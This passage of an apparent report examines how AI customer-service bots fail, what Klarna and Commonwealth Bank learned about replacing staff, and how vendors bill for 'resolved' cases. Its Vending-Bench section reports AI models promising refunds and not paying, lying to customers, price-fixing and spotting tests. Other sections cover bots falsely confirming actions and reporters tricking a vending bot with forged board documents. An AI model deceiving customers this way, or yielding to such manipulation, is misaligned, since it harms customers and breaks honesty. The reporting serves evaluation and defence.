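The invented rule probably did more damage than the logouts. Customers will often put up with a technical fault for a few days if they expect a repair, but a permanent restriction gives them a reason to leave. PYMNTS calls this kind of error "confabulation", in which a system lacks the answer and generates something that sounds right.

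Human agents also guess when they don't know the answer, but an agent who heard the same strange problem from several customers in one morning would probably ask a colleague about it. A company can add a similar check to its chatbot by counting related complaints and alerting engineers when the number jumps. It can also require the bot to quote the current text of any policy it states, and to pass the question to a person when it can't. The quoting rule wouldn't have helped Air Canada if the bot's stored text was wrong, but it would probably have stopped Sam from inventing a policy.

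Labeling Sam as a bot would have helped less. Customers might have doubted the answer, but they would still have needed someone at Cursor to tell them the actual rule.

### A coupon that "does not count"

A chatbot can also get the policy right and still mislead a customer about what will happen next. *The AI service paradox* (Ji, 2026) describes a case in China in which a chatbot promised a consumer a compensation coupon within 24 hours. When the coupon didn't arrive, a human agent said "the AI's response does not count" and refused to honor the promise. Ji doesn't identify the company, so it is unclear whether the bot was allowed to offer coupons. China has since adopted a voluntary national standard for how bots and human agents should work together.

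The coupon case differs from the invented rule at Cursor, and both differ from a bot's claim to have done something it hasn't. Each fault needs a different check:

| Fault | Example | How the company could find it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of policy | Cursor's one-device rule | Compare the bot's statements with the written policy |
| Promise that nobody carries out | The coupon | List the bot's promises and check each one after its deadline |
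| False report of a completed action | "I've canceled your plan", when the plan is still active | Compare the message with the account record at that moment |

Human agents break promises too, and probably did in the CFPB complaint about a bank that kept promising to open a dispute. People forget, go off shift or fail to pass on a note. A language-model agent can promise that a coupon will arrive tomorrow when it simply has no tool for issuing coupons. Once the chat ends, nothing will happen unless the bot has entered a task in a system that a person or another program later acts on.

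A company can therefore limit the bot to promises it has a tool to record. The tool would create the task, set the deadline and alert a human agent if nothing had happened by then.

### Models that decided not to pay

Sometimes a model makes a promise and then deliberately breaks it. The clearest examples come from Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses. A model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It orders stock, sets prices and answers e-mails, including customers' requests for refunds. In another version, several models compete at the same location.

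In a test from February 2026, a customer named Bonnie complained to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about an expired Snickers bar. The model promised her a $3.50 refund but never sent it. In reasoning quoted by Claude World, it decided that every dollar counted. Its review of the year listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and said it had saved hundreds of dollars. Inc. reports that Andon Labs described this as lying to customers about refunds.

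Later models varied a good deal:

- **Claude Opus 4.8 (May).** Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deceptive behavior that it had seen in earlier Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still took part in price-fixing.
- **Claude Fable 5 (June).** In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation.
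- **Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (summer).** Across six competitive runs, Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).
- **Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 (September).** Opus 5.5 refused refunds, and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, refused most of them, as Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports.

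An open refusal is less deceptive than what happened to Bonnie, because the customer knows they have been refused and can complain to someone else. Opus 5 did something between the two in one run, when it reasoned that it could ignore refund e-mails because answering them would use money and computing time and there was no clear penalty for silence.

Treating customers badly didn't earn the models much. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds were about $109 per run, and it averaged a final $9,619 when it ran a machine alone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average in the September comparison, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so a model that never lied could still have made false statements.

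A company can't use these results to estimate how often its own bot would cheat customers. The models had a single goal, and breaking a promise had few consequences. They may also have known they were being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took customers' complaints for test questions and remembered details from the paper that describes the simulation. A model might behave worse if it thinks no real person will suffer, or better if it thinks someone is watching.

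Still, the simulation resembles some real service desks. Vonage's retention agents also had a performance measure to protect, their save rate. Most human agents have no such incentive to withhold a $3.50 refund, because it isn't their money. A company can avoid creating that incentive for its bot by not giving it a target for money saved. TechRepublic also recommends explicitly instructing the bot not to refuse valid claims, and having a person review any denial of a refund above a set amount.

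Broken promises have also occurred outside simulations. In an earlier trial, a Claude model acted as if it had a body and offered to meet customers while wearing a blazer and tie. It also promised refunds but never paid them, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The model may have been confused about what it could do rather than trying to keep the money, but the customers still did not get their money back.

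### Saying that a job is done

A chatbot that falsely says it has completed an action can do more harm than one that breaks a promise, because the customer has no reason to follow up. A customer who was promised a coupon will notice when it doesn't come, but one who was told that a cancellation went through may find out only from the next bill, and may have missed a deadline by then.

A bot may confirm a change that was never made because it wrote the confirmation without calling the tool that makes the change. It may also call the tool, get an error and leave the error out of its reply. Or the tool may accept the request and a later step may fail, in which case the bot has passed on another system's mistake.

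A newer model isn't necessarily more honest about its failures. Andon Labs found that in the vending simulations, Claude Fable 5 went back to deceptive negotiating tactics that the earlier Opus 4.8 had largely dropped.

Companies can measure this fault more easily than the other two, because they already hold both halves of the evidence:

false completion rate = confirmations with no matching change in the records ÷ all confirmations

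Suppose a bot tells 2,000 customers in a month that it has issued a refund, but the payment system shows refunds for only 1,960 of them. The rate of false refund claims is 40 ÷ 2,000, or 2%. The company can also identify the 40 customers and refund them before they complain.

Human agents make the same mistake when they click the wrong button or say "that's all done" before the page has loaded. Whether the agent is a person or a chatbot, the confirmation should come from the system that makes the change, as with a bank dispute.

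### Customers who talk a bot into things

Customers can also exploit a bot's tendency to agree. Someone might claim to be a manager, invent a rule that entitles them to a discount, attach a forged document or hide instructions for the bot in an ordinary message. They may want a free product or some other concession, or a change to an account, such as a new e-mail address that lets them reset the password.

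In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported on a vending machine, run by a Claude model, that Anthropic and Andon Labs had put in its newsroom. Reporters persuaded the bot to cut its prices to zero, and it gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation. After the companies added a second bot to supervise the first, the reporters produced fake board documents, and everything was soon free again. The business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The reporters were trying to break the system, so the losses don't show how ordinary customers would behave, but some of a real company's customers will also try to break its chatbot.

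Some models have been too trusting even without such elaborate tricks. Andon Labs, cited by Futurism, thinks GPT-5.1 did poorly in the simulation because it trusted its suppliers too much. In one case it paid a supplier before receiving the order details.

Fraudsters have also long fooled human agents by phoning companies and pretending to be someone else. But a human agent may become suspicious when the same caller tries a fifth story. If a bot treats each chat as new, a customer can easily keep trying. If a trick works on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People can also share wording that works, just as Paul English's readers shared ways around phone menus.

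Companies therefore need limits that the conversation can't change. The payment system can reject any refund above a cap, and a separate program can verify identity and count attempts across chats. Account changes need stricter checks than small refunds, because the company loses the money when a bot gives away a $20 coupon, but a customer who never took part in the chat is harmed when it gives their account to the wrong person.

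### Who pays for a bot's mistakes

Rivers's decision is clear about false statements on a company's website, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. In a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada tried to rely on the terms of its contract but never supplied them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a disclaimer in the small print would have protected the airline.

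There seems to be no comparable ruling on a customer service bot from 2025 or 2026. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (October 2026), Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha still used the Canadian decision to discuss the liability of South African companies.

The closest recent ruling concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. On June 9, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google liable for false claims in summaries that linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources made that connection. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. According to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026), Google said that the case concerned isolated errors and that it would challenge the judgment.

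The publishers were the subjects of the false claims rather than customers who relied on them, so the ruling doesn't settle what a service bot's owner owes customers. But Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, and this failed, as Air Canada's similar point about the link did. A company probably shouldn't expect an "AI can make mistakes" notice under its chat window to protect it.

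The Canadian reasoning is harder to apply to promises. Moffatt spent money because of a false statement. The Chinese customer may not have spent any money in reliance on the coupon, so under similar rules they would probably have to argue that the promise itself was binding. Treating the bot as part of a website doesn't help much here, because companies don't usually negotiate through web pages. Heaton cites an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. On that view, "the AI's response does not count" would be a weak defense, because a bot's promise would bind a company in roughly the same circumstances as an employee's.

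Neither approach should reward people who trick a bot. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to believe the airline's answer, whereas someone who forges a document to get a free PlayStation knows the company never meant to give it away.

Even a clear rule would put only limited pressure on companies, because the sums are small and claiming takes effort. Moffatt's award came 15 months after the chat. If the same bad advice cost 200 passengers $650 each, or $130,000 in total, and four of them pursued their claims to a decision, the airline would pay about $3,250, at $812 each. Cursor faced pressure much faster, because its customers shared their experiences in public and could cancel within minutes.

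When one customer proves that a bot gave bad advice, the company can search its chat logs for everyone else who received the same answer and repay them, without making each person produce a screenshot and go to a tribunal. Airlines could rarely search phone calls this way before software could transcribe them.

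## Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and the return of human staff

Companies accept the risk of a bot's mistakes partly because they expect it to do the work of many people. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, made the best-known claim that a bot could do this in February 2024. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, had a similar expectation when it announced 45 job cuts in July 2025. Both companies later said they needed more human staff than they had planned.

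### Klarna's first month

Klarna's assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, had been live for a month when the company published its results. According to the press release, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant:

- had held 2.3 million conversations, or two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats;
- did the work of 700 full-time human agents;
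- matched human agents' satisfaction scores;
- had reduced repeat inquiries by 25%;
- let customers finish in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes before.

Klarna expected a $40 million improvement in profit, as Fortune (2024) reported. Shares in the call-center operator Teleperformance fell sharply.

Klarna's figure of 700 agents is an estimate of how many workers the bot's chats would have required, not a count of people who left. That is about 3,300 chats per agent per month. An agent working 160 hours a month would have just under three minutes for each, far less than the 11 minutes Klarna said customers used to need. Klarna may have assumed that human agents handle several chats at once, or the 11 minutes may have included waiting. The bot may also have handled mostly chats that a person could have finished quickly.

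If the bot passed difficult problems to people, its chats would be shorter and lead to fewer repeat contacts even if it was no better than a person at the same problem. It could also match human agents' satisfaction scores while giving worse service. Suppose customers rate human agents 4.5 out of 5 on simple problems and 3.5 on hard ones, so that agents who handle an even mix average 4. A bot that handles only simple problems and scores 4 would match that average, although it does half a point worse than people on the problems it takes.

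### The change of course in 2025

Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year while it built up its AI. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, still said that AI could already do every human job. By May he had changed his emphasis, admitting that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organized the work and that the result was "lower quality" (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025).

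Klarna began testing what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber-type" arrangement, in which people log in from home to answer customers. He hoped it would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna employed through contractors, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He also said customers should always be able to reach a person.

Klarna's change fell far short of a return to the old system. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company still wasn't replacing employees who left, except for freelance customer service agents. Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks later that month, as March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

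Klarna's published figures showed no sign of the lower quality he had described. In its results for the first quarter of 2025, summarized by Customer Experience Dive (2025), the company said customer satisfaction had held steady and the cost of customer service had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 per transaction in two years. Transactions here are purchases, not customer service contacts, so this cost can fall simply because people buy more. The two-year period also began long before the assistant was launched.

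Average satisfaction can hold steady while quality falls if most customers have simple problems and the rest get worse service. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment" (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). She said customers had complained of generic answers and a bot that couldn't deal with complicated questions, and that Klarna had laid off people with valuable knowledge of the company.

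The same article says a Klarna spokesperson reported in May that the assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries, had reduced repeat issues by 25% and had improved response times by 82%. All three figures match the first month's results, including the fall from 11 minutes to two, which is a drop of 82%. Klarna may therefore have been repeating those results instead of reporting new measurements.

### Where Klarna stands in 2026

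The bot's role has kept growing. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Klarna said the assistant did the work of more than 800 people and had saved $39 million in 2024, almost exactly what the company had forecast. The Information said those savings looked "pitifully small" after so much publicity. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. WhiteSight, a consultancy, reported in *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (May 2026) that the assistant handles 80% of customer service chats.

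If the 80% figure is right, people were answering a smaller share of chats than before Siemiatkowski's admission. Klarna changed how it hired people and promised customers access to them, but it kept the bot. In November, Klarna announced a separate personal assistant that shops for customers through WhatsApp and iMessage (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

No outsider seems to have checked the share of chats Klarna's bot handles, its satisfaction scores, its handling times or its effect on repeat contacts. The filing's $39 million figure has some credibility because companies can face legal action for misleading investors. But it is still Klarna's own estimate, because nobody can observe what Klarna would have spent without the bot.

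Total spending is easier to verify. Klarna's customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up 19% from $42 million a year earlier. The number of active users rose by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. This fall is consistent with a useful saving from AI but doesn't prove one, since a growing company can spread many costs over more customers.

Klarna also reported in February 2026 that it had 49% fewer employees than at the end of 2022, and credited AI. The drop is weak evidence about customer service, because the count probably never included the few thousand human agents employed by contractors.

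### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank put a voice bot on its customer inquiry line in 2025. In July it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of the bot. These were half of a round of 90 cuts, according to the Cootamundra Herald. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that the bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week.

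But members told the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union said the bank repeatedly refused to be open about its call volumes, so the union took a dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

The bank reversed the job cuts on August 21. It said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologized to the 45 employees and let them keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank also conceded workloads had increased. According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

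The bank's plan looks odd even if the bot worked as expected. If each of the 45 employees worked 38 hours a week and spent 80% of that time on calls, their calls would have taken 1,368 hours a week in total. For 2,000 fewer calls a week to free that much time, each call would have to last about 41 minutes. Calls to a bank's general inquiry line are usually much shorter. The bank may have counted on other savings, but it doesn't seem to have explained them publicly.

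The voice bot may have dealt with 2,000 calls a week while other causes pushed the total up by more, so the episode doesn't show that it failed. The bank could have measured the bot's effect by sending a random tenth of callers straight to human agents, then comparing the staff time needed per caller in each group over the following month, including repeat calls. General changes in demand would have affected both groups alike.

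The union called the reversal a major win but warned in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that the bank could still replace people with machines. The dispute would have been much harder to win without the union's evidence from the phone lines, because the bank controlled the call records.

### Why staffing falls more slowly than containment

Commonwealth Bank had defended the bot partly by saying that it automated simple queries, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). Most companies sensibly automate these queries first, but they also take human agents the least time, so automating them removes a smaller share of the agents' work than of their calls.

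In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 contacts a day. Each human agent can spend six hours a day on them.

| Type of problem | Contacts per day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 600 | 4 | 2,400 |
| Moderate | 300 | 8 | 2,400 |
| Hard | 100 | 24 | 2,400 |
| All | 1,000 | 7.2 on average | 7,200 |

The company needs 20 human agents. It then installs a bot that solves all the simple problems, and later a better one that also solves the moderate ones:

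| | No bot | Bot solves simple problems | Bot solves simple and moderate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Contacts for human agents | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Average handling time | 7.2 minutes | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Human agents needed | 20 | 14 | 7 |

At 60% containment the company still needs 70% of its staff, and at 90% it needs about a third. As a formula:

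share of human work saved = containment rate × (average human time for the contacts the bot takes ÷ average human time for all contacts)

With the simple bot, this is 0.6 × (4 ÷ 7.2), or 33%. The actual cut, from 20 agents to 14, is slightly smaller because the company has to round up to a whole number of agents.

A manager who cut staff by 60% would keep eight people. They could do 2,880 minutes of work a day, but 4,800 minutes of work would come in. That would leave 160 contacts unfinished on the first day, and some of those customers would call again on the second.

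Real bots also fail at some simple problems. If 60 of the 600 customers come back to a human agent, and each call takes six minutes because the customer has to explain what the bot did, the company needs a fifteenth person. Its managers may also misread the rise in average handling time from 7.2 minutes to 12 as a sign that staff have become slower, when it rose only because the easy calls have gone.

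Klarna's figures fit this pattern loosely. Its bot handled two-thirds of chats and did the work of about 800 people, while a few thousand human agents remained. If there were 2,000 to 3,000 of them, the bot did 21% to 29% of the combined work. The human agents may also have answered phone calls and e-mails, so harder chats may not fully explain the difference. HMRC had a similar problem when it cut staff, as its calls became fewer but longer.

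The effect isn't inevitable. A bot that took long but routine jobs, such as collecting the details of an insurance claim, could save a larger share of the work than its share of contacts. As language-model agents improve, they can also take harder cases. A company can tell which situation it is in from how long human agents used to spend on the kinds of contact the bot now finishes.

### Three-quarters of companies rolled back a bot

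The most quoted evidence that companies are retreating from AI customer service comes from Sinch, a Swedish company that sells messaging and voice services to businesses. Sinch (2026) announced in May that 74% of large companies had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent.

Its survey covered 2,527 senior managers in ten countries and six industries, all at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. As explained in Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), an independent panel company recruited them, and the survey excluded organizations that neither used AI in customer communications nor planned to. Respondents were asked whether a deployed AI agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) gives the answers:

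| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, because of leaked personal or other data | 30.7% |
| Yes, because of false statements or a risk to the brand | 20.8% |
| Yes, because the company couldn't trace what the agent had done | 16.8% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 5.9% |
| No | 22.8% |
| Don't know | 3.0% |

A company that turned off one bot for an afternoon would answer yes to the question, as would one that gave up on AI. The word "ever" also makes a yes more likely for companies with many bots. If each bot independently had a 30% chance of a rollback, a company with four bots would have a 76% chance of answering yes (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a company with one.

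Sinch describes the 74% rollback rate as applying to companies that had AI agents in operation, which were 62% of those surveyed. If so, about 46% of all the companies surveyed had rolled back an agent.

The wording could understate the problem in one respect, because a company that withdrew a bot for annoying customers or costing too much might not call that a governance failure. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) also reports a higher rate among technical leaders (77%) than among business leaders (69%).

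Companies that said their safeguards were fully mature had a higher rollback rate, 81%. Sinch thinks better monitoring lets these companies notice failures that others miss. That is plausible, but some companies may have built strong safeguards only after a bot failed, and those with more bots have more reason to build them. The survey results fit all of these explanations.

Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so it has a clear commercial interest in how people read the results. Its North American brochure, *The AI Production Paradox*, tells companies, "The problem isn’t your AI. It’s your comms infrastructure". Sinch says it didn't direct the findings. This is more reason to doubt the diagnosis than the basic count, because a company selling services for AI agents gains little from making them look unreliable unless it can also sell a fix.

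The survey is poor evidence of a general return to human staff, because 98% of the companies planned to spend more on AI communications in 2026. Rollbacks still matter for staffing, since 35% of respondents named a surge in work for human agents as the main consequence of a failure. In the invented example, if the simple bot goes down for a day, 14 people have to do the work of 20.

### Evidence from outside the vendors

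Sinch's findings echo a 2025 Gartner analysis, which found that companies were backtracking on AI customer service and rehiring people, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*. Gartner sells advice to companies deciding whether to buy bots, though it doesn't sell the bots themselves. The HMRC audit is stronger evidence that planned staff cuts can outpace the fall in work, because the auditors could see the department's records.

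The Consumer Reports survey is more useful than a survey of managers for judging how customers fared. People who thought they were dealing with a bot were much less likely to get help. ITPro also mentions research by the software company Pega in which more than half of customers weren't confident that companies used AI responsibly in customer service. That research measures trust, which can be low even where the bot solves most problems.

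In the Alibaba experiment, the clearest test of a mixed team, the bot saved time on suitable chats but lowered customers' ratings. AI callers did worse than people in Choi, Huang and colleagues' study of debt collection, which is closer to a test of full replacement. The gap could be smaller elsewhere, because many service contacts are easier than persuading someone to repay a loan.

### Software that advises human agents

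A company can also keep a person in every conversation and give that person an AI assistant. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied this design in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), using data on 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. The assistant read each chat as it happened and suggested replies and relevant documents. The human agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

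The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. With the assistant, human agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved by about 30%. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The researchers think the assistant spread the habits of the best workers, since the model had learned from their conversations. Employees with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. Experts had less to gain from suggestions based on what they already did, and the suggestions may sometimes have distracted them.

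A 15% gain in problems solved per hour means the same work takes about 13% less time (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15), so the company in the invented example could manage with 18 people instead of 20. A bot would save more if it actually solved all the simple problems, but a human agent can catch the assistant's mistakes before a customer sees them. The data come from an early system built on a version of GPT-3, so they are a poor guide to how much a current model could help.

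Companies can use a bot together with an assistant that advises human agents. If the bot handles all the simple problems, new employees have no easy cases to learn on, but the assistant could help them with the harder ones. The assistant seems best suited to moderately rare problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains there, because human agents had seen few such cases but the model had enough examples to give good advice. On very rare problems the model has little to learn from, so a company still needs experienced people. Klarna's freelancers who log in from home could help on busy days, but they are unlikely to have that experience unless they stay for a long time.

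## How vendors and researchers count a solved case

Klarna measured its own assistant. When a company instead rents a bot from a software vendor, it often pays for each case the bot solves, so the two sides need a rule for deciding when a case is solved. The rule has to work on thousands of chats a day without asking every customer. Researchers who test bots can judge success more easily because they invent the customer and the problem, so they know the right result in advance.

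### What four vendors charge for

Fin is a customer service bot made by a company of the same name, formerly Intercom. The business software company Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy the company for about $3.6 billion. Fin charges $0.99 per "outcome", usually a resolution. The company counts a resolution as confirmed if the customer writes something like "that helped". If the customer leaves without asking for more help, or writes nothing for 24 hours after the bot's last answer, the company assumes the bot solved the problem. It charges once per conversation, however many questions the customer asks.

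Zendesk, whose software many support departments use, waits longer and then checks whether the bot dealt with the request. After 72 hours without a follow-up, it uses a language model to review the conversation, according to its help pages. Companies using the bot pay only for requests judged resolved. Each resolution costs $1.50 if bought in advance and $2 otherwise, according to Tutova (2026), in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*. Plans also include a small allowance. A company with 20 staff accounts on the Enterprise plan gets $200 a month, enough for 100 resolutions at $2 each. When the allowance runs out, Zendesk by default keeps the bot running and bills for the extra resolutions. A company can pause the bot instead, which sends more customers to human agents.

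Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists the company's bots at $2 per conversation or $0.10 per action, such as looking up an order. In Salesforce's example, a customer asks where an order is, which triggers two actions. That chat would cost $0.20 by the action and $2 by the conversation. In July 2026 Salesforce added Help Agent, a ready-made bot priced at $2 per resolution.

Ada, another bot vendor, doesn't publish its prices. Its competitor Quiq reports that most of Ada's customers pay per conversation, and that a listing on Amazon's software marketplace offers 60,000 conversations for $33,000, or 55 cents each. Ada still counts resolutions for its reports, and some large customers pay per resolution.

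| | Main price | When a customer falls silent | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 per outcome | Solved after 24 hours | A fixed rule |
| Zendesk | $1.50 or $2 per resolution | Check after 72 hours | Zendesk's model |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 per resolution | Solved after 2 hours in a chat, 10 minutes on a call | A fixed rule |
| Ada | About $0.55 per conversation in one listing | Check after 24 hours in a web chat, 72 hours by e-mail | Ada's model |

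The case against charging per conversation is that the buyer pays for failures. Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* points out that if the bot resolves 60% of conversations, 40% of the money goes on the rest. At $2 per conversation, each resolved case then costs $3.33. But the comparison also depends on the price. At the same 60% rate, a company pays about as much at 59 cents per conversation as at 99 cents per resolution. Charging per conversation also gives the vendor no reason to count a failure as a success, though it gives less reason to improve the bot.

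### When the customer stops replying

A customer who stops replying may be satisfied. They may also have given up, or be on the phone to a human agent. Fin's terms are unusually frank about this. If a frustrated customer just leaves after getting an answer, Fin counts an assumed resolution and bills $0.99 for it. It makes some exceptions:

- If the bot notices the frustration and passes the customer to a person, there is no charge.
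- If the bot's last message was a question, silence doesn't count as a resolution.
- If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin takes the charge off, even in a later billing period.

The last exception is valuable, but it covers only people who come back to the same chat. If they phone instead, the charge stands.

Salesforce's advertising is harder to reconcile with its billing rules. Its launch announcement promises no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Martin asked Salesforce executive Prasad Raje how billing works. Salesforce bills $2 when the session times out if the chat has enough messages on both sides and the customer neither complains nor asks for a person. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje said Salesforce can't see why a customer leaves. Salesforce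 can therefore bill for an unhappy customer who leaves without saying so.

If a company disputes a charge, Salesforce will supply the transcripts to show that it applied the rules correctly. The transcripts won't help the company dispute a charge for a customer who gave up quietly, since the rules allow it. The rules Raje gave also seem to allow a charge after a human agent takes over, provided the customer's last feedback is positive. But according to the announcement, there is no charge if the customer asks for a person.

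There is little public evidence of how many silent customers gave up. A Zendesk customer, replying to the company's forum post *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (shawna11, 2024), wrote that in about 60% of its "automated resolutions" the person had simply left. That figure covers everyone who went silent, including some who had presumably got what they needed. *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate* (Lazzaro, 2026), an article for Ada, cites a finding by Simplr, another chatbot company, that in up to 20% of contained cases the customer left because the bot was unhelpful. The 20% is a maximum, and both Ada and Simplr sell alternatives to counting containment. But if even 10% of silent customers gave up, a buyer with 10,000 assumed resolutions a month would be paying for 1,000 failures.

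The waiting periods are also short for many problems. If a bot says a refund will arrive in five working days, the customer has no reason to complain until after all of these vendors have counted the case as solved. In their study of Alibaba, Wang and colleagues gave customers seven days to come back.

Phone calls leave even less time. Salesforce's session limit for voice is ten minutes. According to Ada's *Resolution rate optimization*, a conversation ends when the caller hangs up, so the model has to classify from the transcript whether the caller was finished or gave up in frustration. Intercom says it charges at most once per call for Fin's voice product, and nothing if the caller asks for a person or hangs up during the transfer.

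These rules can confuse even vendors. At a customer event, Intercom said it wouldn't bill for a chat if a human agent replied after the bot's answer. It later corrected this on its forum, in a reply to the user bosbeest in the thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. Under the current terms, a business pays if its customer has had an answer and hasn't asked for more help, even if a human agent joins the chat. A business can therefore pay for a resolution in a chat where its own staff noticed that the bot was wrong and stepped in to correct it.

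### A second model reads the transcript

Zendesk and Ada try to separate satisfied customers from those who gave up by using a model to evaluate each chat. Ada's model counts a case as resolved only if the bot's replies were relevant, accurate and safe, and no human agent took over. This is better than counting a case as resolved when the customer stops replying, because a model can easily detect a failure such as a bot explaining how to change a password to a customer who asked about a late parcel.

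One of Ada's staff told OpenAI that in early tests, its system agreed with a human reader on whether a chat was resolved 80% to 90% of the time. Ada was then using GPT-4, so its current model may well do better. Even 90% agreement can be less impressive than it sounds, because if the bot solved 70% of cases, a judge that marked every chat as resolved would agree with the human reader 70% of the time.

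A human reader also sees only the conversation, so they can't tell whether a refund arrived. If a bot writes "I've canceled your plan" and hasn't, the transcript looks like a success. The grading model checks accuracy largely against the company's documents, so it may also pass a wrong answer if those documents contain the mistake. Air Canada's chatbot could have passed if its wrong advice had come from a stored help article.

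A bot's resolution rate can change because the vendor has changed how it assesses conversations, even if the bot stays the same. Ada began introducing a new version of its assessment on November 10, 2026, and warns that a company's resolution rate may rise or fall as a result. Past conversations keep their old labels, so a manager who compares October with December may be comparing labels from two different versions. In notes on an earlier change, Ada described errors in which the model marked a case as resolved even though the customer had explicitly said otherwise. When staff tell Ada that they disagree with a label, Ada uses the feedback to improve the model but doesn't change the label.

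Zendesk (2026) describes its check as independent because one model handles the chat and another evaluates it. But Zendesk runs both models and earns money when the second counts a case as solved. There is no evidence that this biases the result. A buyer could check by randomly selecting 200 of the cases it paid for and asking those customers a week later whether they still had the problem. If 30 of the 200 did, the true failure rate would probably be between 10% and 20%, enough to raise at the next contract negotiation. Customers who ignore the survey could skew the result, so the buyer should also look at their accounts.

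### The same 1,000 chats

In May 2026 Zendesk changed how it calculates its headline resolution rate. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) gives the formulas before and after. An invented example shows how much such a change can matter:

| What happened | Chats | Solved by the bot |
|---|---|---|
| The customer only said hello, or sent spam | 80 | 0 |
| A human agent took over | 270 | 0 |
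| The bot answered, the customer asked for nothing more, and the model approved | 500 | 470 |
| The bot answered, the customer asked for nothing more, and the model did not approve | 150 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 530 |

The model is right in 560 of the 650 chats it reads, or 86%. These are the rates a company could report:

| Method | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 730 ÷ 1,000 | 73% |
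| Assumed resolution | 650 ÷ 1,000 | 65% |
| Zendesk until May 18, 2026 | 500 ÷ 1,000 | 50% |
| Zendesk since then | (500 + 150) ÷ 1,000 | 65% |
| Ada | 500 ÷ (1,000 − 80) | 54% |
| Actually solved by the bot | 530 ÷ 1,000 | 53% |

Zendesk's old formula counted only cases that the model approved. The new one also counts cases that the model did not approve but where the customer stopped replying, which Zendesk calls "contained resolutions". In the example, the rate rises from 50% to 65% although the bot solves no more problems.

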